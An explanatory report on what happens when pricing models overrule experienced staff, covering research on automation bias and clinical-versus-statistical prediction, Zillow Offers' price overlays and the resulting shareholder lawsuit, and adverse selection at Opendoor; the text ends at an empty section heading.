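# When pricing models overrule experienced staff: the losses and what they show about deferring to automation

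## How a pricing model comes to overrule the people who used to set prices

A pricing model is a statistical or machine-learning procedure that turns data about an asset or product into a price or an estimate of its value. Companies use them to make offers on houses, set rents and pick out shares that look cheap. People used to do this work themselves, and many still do, alongside a model they sometimes disagree with. Some companies have used the model's price despite objections from staff who knew the market, and a few of those companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. But there is also good evidence that staff who overrule a model often make its prices worse.

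### What goes in, what comes out and how far off it is

The best-known pricing model is probably the Zestimate, the home-value estimate that Zillow, an American property website, publishes for more than 110 million homes. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, a neural network (a model that learns its own formula from examples) uses county tax records, earlier sales, floor area, location, the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the season. If the home is for sale, the network also uses the asking price and the days on the market. It produces a single figure and a range around it, which Zillow updates several times a week.

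A pricing model can't account for facts that nobody has recorded. If an owner remodels the kitchen without telling the tax assessor, the model may value the home with the old kitchen. County records also don't cover how a house smells. Facts like these, which one party knows and the model does not have, are called private information. Zillow advises people to visit the home or pay for an appraisal in addition to using its estimate.

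Companies usually state a model's accuracy as a median error. Zillow's *The Zestimate Explained* describes the calculation, which compares each estimate with the price at which the home then sold, ranks the errors by size, and takes the middle one. A model with a median error of 2% is therefore accurate to within 2% only about half the time. In July 2025 Zillow put its median error at 1.83% for homes on the market and 7.01% for homes that were not for sale. Redfin, a rival property company, gives 1.96% for homes on the market. For $400,000 houses, half of Zillow's on-market estimates would miss by more than about $7,300, and half of its off-market estimates by more than about $28,000.

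When a home is on the market, the model can use the asking price, which already reflects the judgment of the seller and an agent, so some of the model's accuracy comes from people. A company that makes its offer before the owner lists the home has no asking price to use, so the larger of the two error figures is the better guide to how accurate its model will be.

A median error also doesn't show whether a model's estimates tend to be too high or too low. If one model is 2% too high on every house, and another is 2% too high on half of them and 2% too low on the rest, both have a median error of 2%. If sellers accepted offers at random, a company that bought a thousand houses would come out about even using the second model's prices, but would overpay for every house using the first's.

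### Four ways to divide the authority

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions that a machine can take over into four: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying that decision out. A pricing model does the analysis and usually much of the information gathering. The company must decide how much of the remaining work, including choosing the price and putting it into effect, to hand over to the model.

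Suppose the model values a house at $400,000. An analyst visits, smells damp and thinks it is worth $370,000. Of the $30,000 difference, $15,000 is a builder's quote for fixing the damp, and the other $15,000 is her hunch about how buyers will react when they walk in. This example leaves out fees and profit, so the company offers what it thinks the house is worth.

| Arrangement | What the analyst does | Final price | Overpayment if she is right |
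|---|---|---|---|
| The model advises | She reads the model's figure and sets her own | $370,000 | $0 |
| The model's price is the default, and staff may change it | She must give a documented reason, and can document only the builder's quote | $385,000 | $15,000 |
| Staff may move the price only within limits, here 2% | She goes as low as the limit allows | $392,000 | $22,000 |
| The company's software sends out the model's price automatically | Nothing | $400,000 | $30,000 |

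The same two estimates, one from the model and one from the analyst, therefore produce four different prices. If the analyst is wrong, the ranking reverses. The seller of a house worth $400,000 will probably turn down an offer of $370,000 and sell to another buyer, so the company misses a sound purchase, a loss that seldom appears in anyone's accounts.

An override is a decision that replaces one party's price with another's. Staff can override the model, a company rule can override the staff, and a manager can override both, so the term is unclear unless we say who overrode whom.

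The arrangement in the second row of the table may not hold in practice. On a day with forty files to clear, the analyst may change nothing, and the company then pays $400,000 even though she had the right to stop it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's account, a superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but one who knows much less than the subordinate will approve it anyway, for fear of picking something worse. Overload and urgency make this more common because they leave less time to find things out. The paper describes people, but the analyst with forty files fits its description of the superior well if the model takes the subordinate's place. From here on, "decision authority" means the right to set the final price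 in practice as well as on paper.

Who holds that authority also affects how much the analyst tries to learn. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm that must give the final say either to an employee or to an AI. The AI identifies the firm's best option with probability E. The employee learns the facts with probability e, which she can raise by working harder, and the effort required, g(e), rises ever more steeply. Her own favourite option is worth b to her, and the AI's choice is worth βb, where β is at most 1. If she has the final say, she raises e until the extra effort needed for a further small increase, g′(e), equals (1 − Eβ)b. If the AI has it, she stops where g′(e) equals (1 − E)b. She therefore never works harder under AI authority, and usually works less, because her findings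 then count only when the AI has failed to identify the best option.

Suppose b is 1, β is 0.8, the effort cost is e²/2, and the AI identifies the best option nine times in ten. The employee then learns the facts 28% of the time if she has the final say, and 10% of the time if she does not. Athey and colleagues describe such an employee as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

The same algebra implies that a mediocre AI can leave the firm worse off than no AI. Suppose the firm gets 80% of its best possible payoff whenever the employee picks the option she prefers. With no AI, she works as hard as she can and the firm gets 80%. With an AI that has the final say but identifies the best option only half the time, the firm gets 70%. The AI has to identify the best option three times in four for the firm to get 80% again. This result is theoretical, with no data behind it, and depends on an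 employee whose effort falls sharply when she is sidelined. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that experts kept on as a safeguard against a mediocre model will keep putting in the effort their expertise requires.

### Deference, and the two ways to get it wrong

Deference means accepting a model's output in place of one's own judgment, whether or not that is wise, though it often is. If the analyst's estimates have a median error of 5% and the model's have a median error of 2%, she should normally accept the model's price, even though doing so will sometimes be a mistake on a particular house. One bad purchase is therefore not enough to show whether she is right to defer as a habit.

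Automation bias means deferring to a system more than its accuracy warrants, so that its errors go unnoticed or uncorrected. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong recommendation, as when the analyst smells the damp but signs off on $400,000 anyway. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when the model has no field for damp, so no warning appears and the analyst never looks.

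The opposite of over-reliance is algorithm aversion, the mistake of rejecting a model that is more accurate than one's own judgment. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats both as forms of the same fault, trust that does not match what the system can do.

It is hard to say in general which of the two is more common. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from experiments with 76,142 participants on how consumers respond to AI. They found a small average aversion, 0.21 standard deviations, that varied greatly with the setting. A separate meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not call for personal treatment. One of its examples is forecasting a product's sales, and pricing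 seems similar. However, both studies mostly concern what people prefer. Disliking a bad model is not a mistake, so dislike alone cannot show how often people make the error.

### Why companies trusted formulas in the first place

The case for letting a formula decide is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of about 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his crime, his sentence and his age, and counted how many were favourable. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the figures for two prison psychiatrists who also made predictions. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count, but their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69%. The psychiatrists could also set aside cases they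 found doubtful, while the count had to cover everyone.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered between 16 and 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. Nearly all the studies involved predicting success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis, and Meehl complained that readers learned too little about how skilled the experts were. In one study, which comes close to the situation of a modern pricing analyst, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 college freshmen. Counsellors who saw the formula's prediction first tended to do worse than the formula alone, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

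Another forty years of studies produced much the same result. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 studies comparing formulas with experts. The formula clearly won in 64, the two were roughly level in another 64, and the experts clearly won in 8, even though in most of the studies they had all the information the formula had and more. A clear win meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The experts' years of experience made little or no difference to the results. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

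Grove and Meehl also rejected the suggestion that an organisation should use both a formula and expert judgement, because it cannot follow both when they disagree. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school still has to admit him or turn him away. A company pricing the damp house has the same problem, because it can make only one offer at a time. Meehl also once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. A company that wants to price thousands of homes a week will find that kind of saving hard to resist, even if the formula is only as good as its staff.

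These findings may not carry over fully to prices, because the studies dealt mainly with health and human behaviour. A seller, unlike a patient given a prognosis, can more or less choose to accept only the offers that err in his favour. The extra information that helped clinicians so little may therefore be worth more to someone who buys houses, since the seller often has it too.

INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* reports a study in which Zestimates raised the value that buyers got beyond what they paid by 5.94% on average, and raised sellers' profits by 4.36%. Even inaccurate estimates helped, because they reduced people's uncertainty about what a home was worth. Poorer neighbourhoods, where the estimates are less accurate, gained the most. But the model only advises buyers and sellers, who both see the estimate and can ignore it,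 so the result supports the first row of the table but does not test the fourth.

### What to ask of each case

A company that uses a pricing model can take a big loss for reasons other than deference to the model. House prices may fall, or a fund may lose money on an idea that everyone there supported. To blame deference, one needs to know what price the model produced and what price the staff would have set at the time, before anyone knew the outcome. If the two prices matched, the staff did not defer to the model. One also needs to know who actually had the authority to decide the price that day.

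An analyst whose bonus depends on how many houses the company buys also has a reason to approve a high price from the model, whether or not she trusts it. Her manager may have the same reason, and from outside their approvals look just like automation bias.

The last and usually hardest question is how much the company would probably have lost anyway. Suppose it pays $400,000 for the damp house, the market drops, and the house sells for $350,000. If the company had paid the analyst's price of $370,000, it would still have lost $20,000, so deferring to the model accounts for $30,000 of the $50,000 loss. But if the seller would have refused $370,000, the company would not have bought the house, and deference accounts for the whole loss. Records rarely show whether the seller would have refused, so any figure for the cost of deference should state that uncertainty.

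The well-documented cases are also a biased sample. Court files and regulators' orders exist because something went wrong and somebody complained. Nobody has reason to sue a company whose model set better prices than its staff for ten years, or one whose staff made a good model's prices worse. The famous losses can show, step by step, how deference goes wrong. Studies of ordinary overrides are better evidence of how often it does, because they record both the model's price and the staff's price, whichever turned out to be right.

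## Zillow Offers: analysts' home prices raised by automatic additions

In April 2018 Zillow, which had earned most of its money by selling advertising to estate agents, started buying houses through a new service called Zillow Offers. This made it an iBuyer, a business that makes quick cash offers for homes with the help of a pricing model, then repairs and resells them. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would end the service, lay off about a quarter of its workforce and write down the value of its homes by as much as $569 million. Part of the problem was that the company's algorithm got house prices wrong, which is the usual explanation. Former employees also describe software that pushed offers well above the prices that the model and the analysts had arrived at.

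Much of the detail comes from *Jaeger v. Zillow*, a lawsuit in which shareholders led by Jeremy Jaeger accused executives of misleading them about the business. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) relies on newspaper reports and the accounts of five unnamed former employees. No trial has tested the employees' accounts, so they are allegations except where Zillow has confirmed them.

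### Too much profit on too few homes

Rich Barton, a co-founder who returned as chief executive in February 2019, wanted Zillow to buy and sell 5,000 homes a month and earn $20 billion a year in revenue from them within three to five years. Zillow's total revenue in 2018 was $1.3 billion. Barton expected the cost per home to fall as volume grew, and he doubted the market would support many competitors. Opendoor, the first iBuyer, had started in 2014 and was well ahead.

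Zillow planned to make little on the houses themselves and hoped to earn its money from transaction fees and from services such as mortgages and title insurance. Its stated aim was to keep the profit or loss per home sold within 2% of the sale price, a "guardrail" that allowed a gain or loss of up to $8,000 on a $400,000 house. A large profit on resale was unwelcome because it was a sign that Zillow had offered the seller too little, and sellers who think an offer is too low go elsewhere.

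An offer usually began with the Zestimate, a model's estimate of the home's price, which Zillow's pricing analysts then adjusted. Other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. If the owner liked the first offer, Zillow sent an inspector and subtracted the cost of repairs to reach a final offer.

In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its first cash offer in some markets. Its chief analytics officer said on television that when owners turned Zillow down and sold elsewhere, their homes went for within 1% of its offers. But this comparison leaves out the homes Zillow bought. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high (adverse selection, which matters more in Opendoor's case), so accuracy on refused offers is weak evidence of accuracy on accepted ones.

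By then Zillow's returns were already better than planned. House prices were rising fast, and the company reported unit economics, before interest, of +668 basis points for the last quarter of 2020 and +549 (about $22,000 on a $400,000 house) for the first quarter of 2021. But purchases had hardly grown, from 1,789 homes to 1,856 over the same two quarters. Zillow sold 1,965 homes in the first quarter of 2021, so its stock of houses was shrinking.

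Offers that are too low would produce both results, since most owners refuse them and the company makes a large profit on the few who accept. Zillow's managers seem to have read the figures this way. A former senior data scientist, whose job included forecasting how many homes the company would buy, told Jaeger's lawyers that Zillow had concluded it was "under-modeling" the rise in prices and making too much money per home. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a senior vice president called the shortfall in purchases a "code red" at a meeting that spring. The first pricing error in this case therefore came from the model, which priced homes too low.

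### Project Ketchup

The company responded with Project Ketchup, an initiative to catch up with Opendoor. The witnesses disagree about when it began, giving dates from February to June 2021.

One acquisitions analyst in the western United States had the main job of pricing homes. He entered the facts about a house in a spreadsheet and calculated an offer. From about March 2021, he said, the spreadsheet added an amount labelled "OCS", for Offer Calibration System, to his price. He could change other values in the spreadsheet but not this one. He got weekly emails telling him not to be "alarmed" if his figures changed.

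A price overlay is an amount, like this one, that software automatically adds to a price set by a model or an analyst. The analyst recalled that the early overlays were around $10,000. Later he priced a home at $800,000 and saw $75,000 added, or 9.4%, and the largest addition he remembered was $100,000. At first about one offer in ten had an OCS value, but almost half did by the summer and nine in ten by September.

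The data scientist gave national averages for the additions, which he knew as "gross pricing overlays" and which included OCS. He said the first came in around the end of May and raised offers by about 400 basis points. By July, he said, the total was 700 to 800 basis points (7% to 8%), or $28,000 to $32,000 on a $400,000 house. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the gross pricing overlay could add "as much as 7%", and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington gave the same maximum when it summarised the allegations in its *Order* (2024) on the lawsuit. An average of 7% to 8% is inconsistent with a maximum of 7%, but the newspaper's figure may cover only one of several additions. The data scientist was also working from memory, so his total is best treated as approximate.

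Zillow also raised its final offers by subtracting less for repairs. A renovation manager in the Southwest said the average repair budget per house fell from $8,000–$10,000 to about $4,500. Another, in the Southeast, said that by June or July Zillow was often waiving some or all of the deduction. A third former employee understood that the company had cut the rates it paid contractors by about 20%.

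Sellers responded, as the purchases in this table show.

| Quarter | Homes bought | Average overlay, as the data scientist recalled it | Unit economics before interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2020 | 1,789 | None | +668 |
| January–March 2021 | 1,856 | None (the analyst dates the first OCS values to about March) | +549 |
| April–June 2021 | 3,805 | About 400 from around the end of May | +576 |
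| July–September 2021 | 9,680 | 700 to 800 by July | −500 to −700 expected on the homes in stock |

In the third quarter, Zillow bought about 3,200 homes a month, still short of Barton's target of 5,000 but more than five times the rate at the start of the year.

The +576 for April to June made the change look harmless. Zillow counts the profit on a home only at resale, and repairs and marketing take time, so it must have bought most of the homes it sold that quarter before the late-May overlay. Unit economics would have looked excellent for months after the company began paying more.

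On 5 August 2021 Zillow told shareholders that its record purchases were a "direct reflection" of, among other things, progress in strengthening its pricing models. The chief financial officer mentioned the neural Zestimate, a new version launched in June to respond faster to the market. Neither statement mentioned overlays, and Jaeger's case came to centre on that omission.

### The objections and the replies

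Several of the former employees said staff noticed the overpayment and talked about it openly. The western analyst told his manager that the OCS values were "screwing the value" of his prices, but the manager never followed up. Other analysts complained to the machine-learning team on Slack. According to the western analyst, that team was "completely adamant" that the machine learning was working properly and the amounts were correct. *The Wall Street Journal* also reported that staff who complained were told the model was working as intended, or got little response.

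People elsewhere in the company got a different answer. When the data scientist asked his superior whether Zillow was worried about overpricing, the superior replied that he didn't make the decisions and that the company had become more willing to take risks. The southeastern renovation manager said that managers in his region discussed the overpayment constantly from May onwards and understood that the leadership had chosen to overpay. By midsummer, he said, Zillow was paying $30,000 to $100,000 above the initial Zestimate in his market.

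These two answers are hard to reconcile. If the leadership had decided to pay more than homes were worth to gain market share, whether the machine learning worked was irrelevant. The analysts were asking whether Zillow should pay these prices, but a team that maintains software can only answer whether the software works as designed. As a result, a business decision that people might have disputed was presented to the analysts as a technical fact.

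Zillow continued to grade the western analyst partly on the accuracy of his valuations. He said the large additions frustrated him because they affected his score, although he had no control over them. The company also asked him to review houses that had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days. Each time, he concluded that the house would have sold at his own price and that the OCS value had made it too expensive. He was judging his own valuations, which makes his conclusions somewhat less reliable. Still, Zillow was collecting evidence about the overlays from people who knew the houses, and by his account it kept applying them to a growing number of offers.

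The data scientist believed Project Ketchup unofficially ended around August, when it was clear that Zillow would catch up with its annual purchase target. He did not think anyone removed the overlay then. The analyst said OCS values continued until November.

### The write-down

In October, analysts at RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, looked at Zillow's listings in Phoenix and concluded that the company had paid too much for a meaningful number of homes. On 18 October Zillow said it would sign no more contracts to buy homes that year, and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later KeyBanc, another investment bank, reported that 66% of Zillow's listed homes, and more than 93% of those in Phoenix, were priced below what the company had paid for them.

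On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers. It wrote down its stock of homes by $304 million for the third quarter and expected to write down a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth, when it would complete purchases it had already agreed to. Including those purchases, it had overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes. Barton said he expected Zillow to lose 5% to 7% on the homes in stock. Zillow's shares fell by about a quarter the next day.

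### Whose error it was

Barton said on the day that the business depended on predicting house prices three to six months ahead, and that Zillow had been unable to do this accurately enough to make it "a safe business to be in". The story of the failed algorithm probably comes from this explanation.

In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court in June 2026 to hear the case, Zillow Group said that unprecedented rises in house prices had led it to make adjustments so that it would not offer sellers too little. When the rises slowed dramatically in the summer of 2021, the adjustments "began to overshoot the mark". By this account, the overlays were meant to make prices more accurate and failed because the market changed.

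The shareholders' law firm, Hagens Berman, disagrees about the motive. It argues in its *Brief in Opposition* that managers had "overridden the pricing model" to buy more homes before anyone had fixed the model. The complaint alleges that they also overruled the analysts. Employees who spoke to *Business Insider* likewise blamed overexuberant managers more than the software. Hagens Berman points out that Barton, when he closed the business, mentioned an "observed error rate" of up to 7% in some instances, which is about the size of the overlay. This is suggestive, but the firm's figure for the overlays is also "up to 7%", and two similar maximums do not show that the overlays caused the errors. Forecasting errors can also run in either direction, and Zillow's had run the other way in the winter.

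Each side's account serves its own interests. Executives look better in a fraud case if they tried to improve a forecast than if they secretly abandoned it. But the two sides no longer dispute that the overlays existed, only what they were for. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion, printed in the *Appendix* to Zillow's petition, the company argued that it had not revealed its use of manual overlays until 9 November 2021, a week after the period covered by the lawsuit.

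The former employees' accounts do not settle the question because they conflict on the most important point. The western analyst believed that the OCS value was itself the machine-learning team's forecast of what the home would be worth in 60 to 90 days, but he could give no specific basis for this belief. The data scientist said that Zillow did not change its algorithms to raise offers, and that the pricing team set the overlays with some involvement from a vice president.

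Some details favour the analyst's account. The additions varied from house to house, as a forecast would, and the machine-learning team defended them as its own work. The data scientist was closer to the decision, though, because he attended the monthly planning meetings where managers discussed the overlays. But his account is mixed, since he remembered managers saying both that they wanted to keep up with a "hot" market, which is a reason based on forecasting, and that they were willing to take more risk, which is not. Managers may also have decided how aggressive to be while software calculated the amount for each home. That would explain why the analysts heard about machine learning and the data scientist heard about risk, but none of the witnesses described such an arrangement.

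If the overlays were a forecast, then a model overruled the analysts, and the managers who let it continue despite the complaints were deferring to it, probably too much. If the overlays were a way to buy more homes, then managers overruled both the model and the analysts, and deference to a model explains very little of the loss. The second reading is somewhat better supported, mainly because the data scientist was better placed to know and the analyst was guessing. Under either reading, the analysts did not defer; they objected, but they had lost the authority to set the price.

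### How much of the loss the overlays explain

Barton expected Zillow to lose 500 to 700 basis points on the homes in its inventory, and the data scientist put the average overlay at 700 to 800. By this estimate, if Zillow had bought the same houses at the prices its analysts and models had produced, without the overlay, it would have roughly broken even or gained up to 300 basis points.

The sum mixes two measures, because the overlay is a share of the offer and unit economics are a share of the resale price. In April to June 2021 Zillow paid 87.1% of the resale price for its homes and made 5.8%, so repairs, holding and selling took about 7.1%. If those costs stayed the same, removing the overlay would change the expected loss to a result between a loss of 50 basis points and a gain of 225. Most of that range is within Zillow's guardrail of 200 basis points either side of zero.

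The same figures can be used to test the opposite case, in which the overlay stays and the market doesn't slow. If Zillow had paid 7% to 8% more for the homes it resold in April to June, its gain of 576 basis points would have become a loss of about 35 to 120 basis points.

| Unit economics, in basis points | Conditions of April–June 2021 | Conditions Zillow faced by November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
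| Without the overlay | +576 (reported) | −50 to +225 (estimated) |
| With an overlay of 700 to 800 | −35 to −120 (estimated) | −500 to −700 (Zillow's forecast) |

On these estimates, neither change alone would have taken Zillow far outside its guardrail, and the large loss required both. An overlay of 7% or 8% was about what Zillow needed to bring the spring's excessive profits down to its target, so the overlay's size alone does not show that managers had stopped caring about accuracy. But the chief financial officer had told investors in May that the boost from the strong housing market was temporary. Zillow still set its offers at a level that made sense only if the boost continued, and it apparently left them there after prices slowed and its own analysts had complained.

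The new Zestimate may have made this worse. If the June version already reflected rising prices, an overlay meant to correct the old version's lag would have counted part of the same rise twice. None of the witnesses confirms this.

The write-down was also close in size to the overlay. Spread over roughly 9,700 homes, $304 million comes to about $31,000 each. Bloomberg reported that Zillow was seeking $2.8 billion for 7,000 of its houses, or $400,000 each, so the write-down was nearly 8% of the value of a typical home. This similarity doesn't prove that the overlay caused the write-down, which also allows for the expected cost of selling.

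These sums assume Zillow would have bought the same houses without the overlay, which is their biggest weakness. Managers raised the offers because too many owners were refusing, and without the overlay many would have kept refusing. Zillow would then have avoided the whole loss on those homes, not just the part due to the overlay. If it had kept buying at the pace of January to March, it would have bought about 7,800 fewer homes in the third quarter. At a loss of 6% on $400,000 per home, that alone would have saved about $190 million. However, the homes it still bought might have done worse than the table suggests, because the owners who accepted the lower offers would have tended to be those whose houses the model had overvalued.

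The figures in the second column of the table also reflect the renovation backlog. In one southeastern market, the renovation manager said, about 300 homes were normally under renovation at any time. By June 2021 some 700 were waiting, and by September about 1,000. Contractors had begun to refuse work at Zillow's reduced rates just as the number of houses rose sharply. Employees put the cost of holding an unsold home at $100 to $300 a day, so an extra month cost $3,000 to $9,000, or 75 to 225 basis points on a $400,000 house. Part of this cost came from the overlays, which led Zillow to buy more houses than it could repair, and part from the separate decision to pay contractors less. Zillow also blamed shortages of labour and materials across the economy.

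The slowdown in prices, which no one at Zillow controlled, would have hurt even an iBuyer with no overlay. The table's estimate of −50 to +225 basis points, compared with +576 in the spring, gives some idea of how much. That estimate depends on one unnamed person's memory of the average overlay. If the true average was 400 basis points, removing it would still leave a loss of roughly 1% to 3%.

So the loss would probably have been smaller without the overlays, and they may account for most of it once the extra purchases are included. That doesn't show how much of the loss came from deferring to a model, which could be almost none.

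### The lawsuit

The courts did not have to decide any of this, because the lawsuit concerned what Zillow told its shareholders, and most of the legal argument was about whether they could sue as a group. On 23 August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington allowed a group lawsuit for people who had bought shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. The judge found that Zillow had not proved that its statements left the share price unaffected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision on 26 September 2025 and refused to rehear the case in January 2026. The Supreme Court declined to review it on 5 October 2026.

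Zillow settled three weeks later, saying on 28 October that it would pay $212.5 million in cash (Stempel, 2026). According to Hagens Berman (2026), this may be the largest securities settlement in the history of that district court. The money is for investors who lost money when the shares fell, and is in addition to Zillow's losses on the houses. The settlement still needed the court's approval when Bishop (2026) described it. The court had scheduled a trial for September 2027, at which the former employees might have had to explain, under questioning from both sides, who set the OCS values and why. If the judge approves the settlement, that trial will not take place.

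## Opendoor: why an accurate pricing model can lose money on accepted offers

An iBuyer can overpay even if its pricing model is right on average and nobody adds an overlay. Owners usually have better information about their house than the model uses, and they turn down low offers, so the company tends to end up with the houses its model overvalued. This is adverse selection, and Opendoor has faced it from the start. For most of its history, the company relied on a large pricing staff as well as a model. Since late 2025, it has been handing much of the staff's work to AI.

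### How a 5% cushion disappears

Suppose a company makes offers on a thousand houses, each worth 100. The model's estimate for each is 100 + e, where the error e follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The median error is then about 3.4%, between the figures Zillow gives for homes on and off the market.

To protect itself, the company offers 5 less than the estimate, or 95 + e. The owners all know that their houses are worth 100, but will take 97 to avoid months of viewings. An owner therefore accepts only if the model has overvalued the house by at least 2%. That is 0.4 standard deviations above the average error, so if the errors are normally distributed, 34% of owners accept.

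The average price the company pays depends on the average error on those houses alone. On a bell curve, values more than c standard deviations above the middle are on average φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)) standard deviations above it, where φ(c) is the height of the curve at the cutoff and 1 − Φ(c) is the share of the curve beyond it. With c at 0.4, this comes to 0.368 / 0.345, or 1.07 standard deviations, which is 5.3%. The company therefore pays 95 + 5.3 = 100.3 on average, which uses up its 5% cushion before it has repaired or resold anything.

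If owners had accepted at random, the same offers would have cost the company 95 on average. The average error across all thousand estimates is zero, so a routine accuracy report wouldn't reveal the problem.

| Standard deviation of the error | Offer | Owners who accept | Average overestimate on those houses | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Estimate less 5% | 34% | 5.3% | 0.3% above value |
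| 5% | The same, plus a 7% overlay | 84% | 1.4% | 3.4% above value |
| 3% | Estimate less 5% | 25% | 3.8% | 1.2% below value |
| 3% | Estimate less 3% | 50% | 2.4% | 0.6% below value |

The second row adds an overlay of the size that Zillow reportedly used, and purchases more than double. If the houses are worth $400,000 each, the company overpays by $11.6 million in total. About $10.1 million of that goes to the 345 owners who would have accepted the lower offer and now get 7% more. The other 497 houses cost the company only $1.4 million more than they are worth, before repairs and holding costs.

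In the last two rows, an inspector visits each house, and her knowledge cuts the standard deviation of the error to 3%. With the same 5% discount, the company buys fewer houses, because it makes fewer of the mistakes that owners were accepting, but it now pays less than the houses are worth. The better information also lets it reduce the discount to 3%. It then buys half the houses and still pays slightly less than their value, so it buys more houses at better prices than it did without her.

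Real owners don't know exactly what their houses are worth, and the less they know, the weaker the selection. Some are also in more of a hurry. If the owners in the first row would take 92 instead of 97, 73% of them would accept, and the company would pay 97.3 on average. Owners like these make the business possible because they accept a lower price in exchange for speed and certainty.

### Why speed costs accuracy

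The economists Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru studied this trade-off in *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (2020), using records of iBuyers' purchases and sales. They found that iBuyers resold houses quickly and earned a spread of about 5% between the buying and selling price. A simple formula based on a house's recorded features did well at explaining the prices iBuyers paid, as one would expect if a model set them.

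iBuyers also chose their houses carefully. They concentrated on places where homes sell fast and where automated valuations have small errors. Buchak and colleagues interpret this as a response to adverse selection. An owner will accept a discount only if the sale is quick, but a quick offer leaves no time to learn the things about a house that a model doesn't capture. If the house is then slow to resell, the company also has to hold it for longer, which makes a pricing mistake more expensive.

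They then built a mathematical model of the market, fitted it to the data, and used it to estimate the effect of better technology. They found that iBuying was profitable only for the houses that are easiest to value and sell, whose owners need a quick buyer least. Better pricing technology expanded the business only a little, because slow resale remained an obstacle. This last result depends on the model's assumptions more than the others do, but it suggests that an iBuyer that wants to grow fast will eventually have to buy houses that its pricing model handles less well.

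### When an estimate changes the price it is estimating

A published estimate may also influence the sale price, which then goes back into the model. If a house sells for too much because the estimate was too high, the sale may appear to confirm the estimate and lead the model to raise its estimates for neighbouring houses.

Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu looked for this loop in Zillow listings from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh (*Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, 2022). They found that Zestimates affected how listings turned out, and that once a house was listed or sold, Zillow quickly updated its estimates for that house and comparable ones.

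But in their simulations the errors died away, because people and the algorithm each passed on only part of any change. If, for example, half of an error in the estimate reaches the sale price, and half of that reaches the next estimate, an error of 4% shrinks to 1% after one round and to 0.25% after two. The start of the pandemic gave them a natural test, and the disturbance that followed the national emergency declaration in March 2020 faded within a few months.

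This is more reassuring about public estimates, which buyers and sellers can ignore, than about an iBuyer that pays whatever its model produces, because the iBuyer's whole error goes into the recorded price. How much of that error feeds back into the model depends on how many of the comparable sales are the company's own. An error that fades from the market within a few months can still cost the company money, because an iBuyer hopes to own a house for only about that long.

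### A model for any market

Opendoor went public in December 2020. Much as at Zillow, an algorithm produced an initial offer, which staff later adjusted for the home's condition, and Opendoor deducted a 5% service charge. Opendoor told investors that its algorithms could "dynamically adjust to leading market indicators" and react to economic conditions in real time. It said this let it keep its annual contribution margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of buying and selling homes) between 4% and 6% in any housing market.

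Opendoor's margin fell from 12.6% in the last quarter of 2020 to 4% a year later, according to *In re Opendoor Technologies Incorporated Securities Litigation* (US District Court for the District of Arizona, 2024). In August 2022, with the housing market slowing, Opendoor sold 42% of its homes for less than it had paid. Its margin for that quarter was −0.7%. Its shares lost 94% of their value between December 2020 and November 2022.

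The high early margins don't show that the model was good at picking houses. A company can overpay slightly for a house and still make a profit if prices rise by 5% while it owns the house. Opendoor said its business was designed to earn fees rather than resale gains, but the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, charged that resale gains were a key contributor to its revenue.

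A model that adjusts slowly to a falling market does worse than the first row of the table suggests. Suppose prices drop and the model's estimate is 3% too high on every house. If the owners know this, 58% of them accept instead of 34%, and the company overpays by 1.4% instead of 0.3%. The company therefore buys the most houses when its model overestimates prices the most. A sudden rise in acceptances might be a warning, though a company trying to grow would probably welcome it.

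Noticing the drop in prices immediately would have solved only part of the problem. Opendoor had warned investors that it could adjust new offers to changing conditions, but that the homes it already owned would largely remain exposed. To avoid a loss on those homes, it would have had to forecast the drop when it bought them months earlier.

### The investors' case

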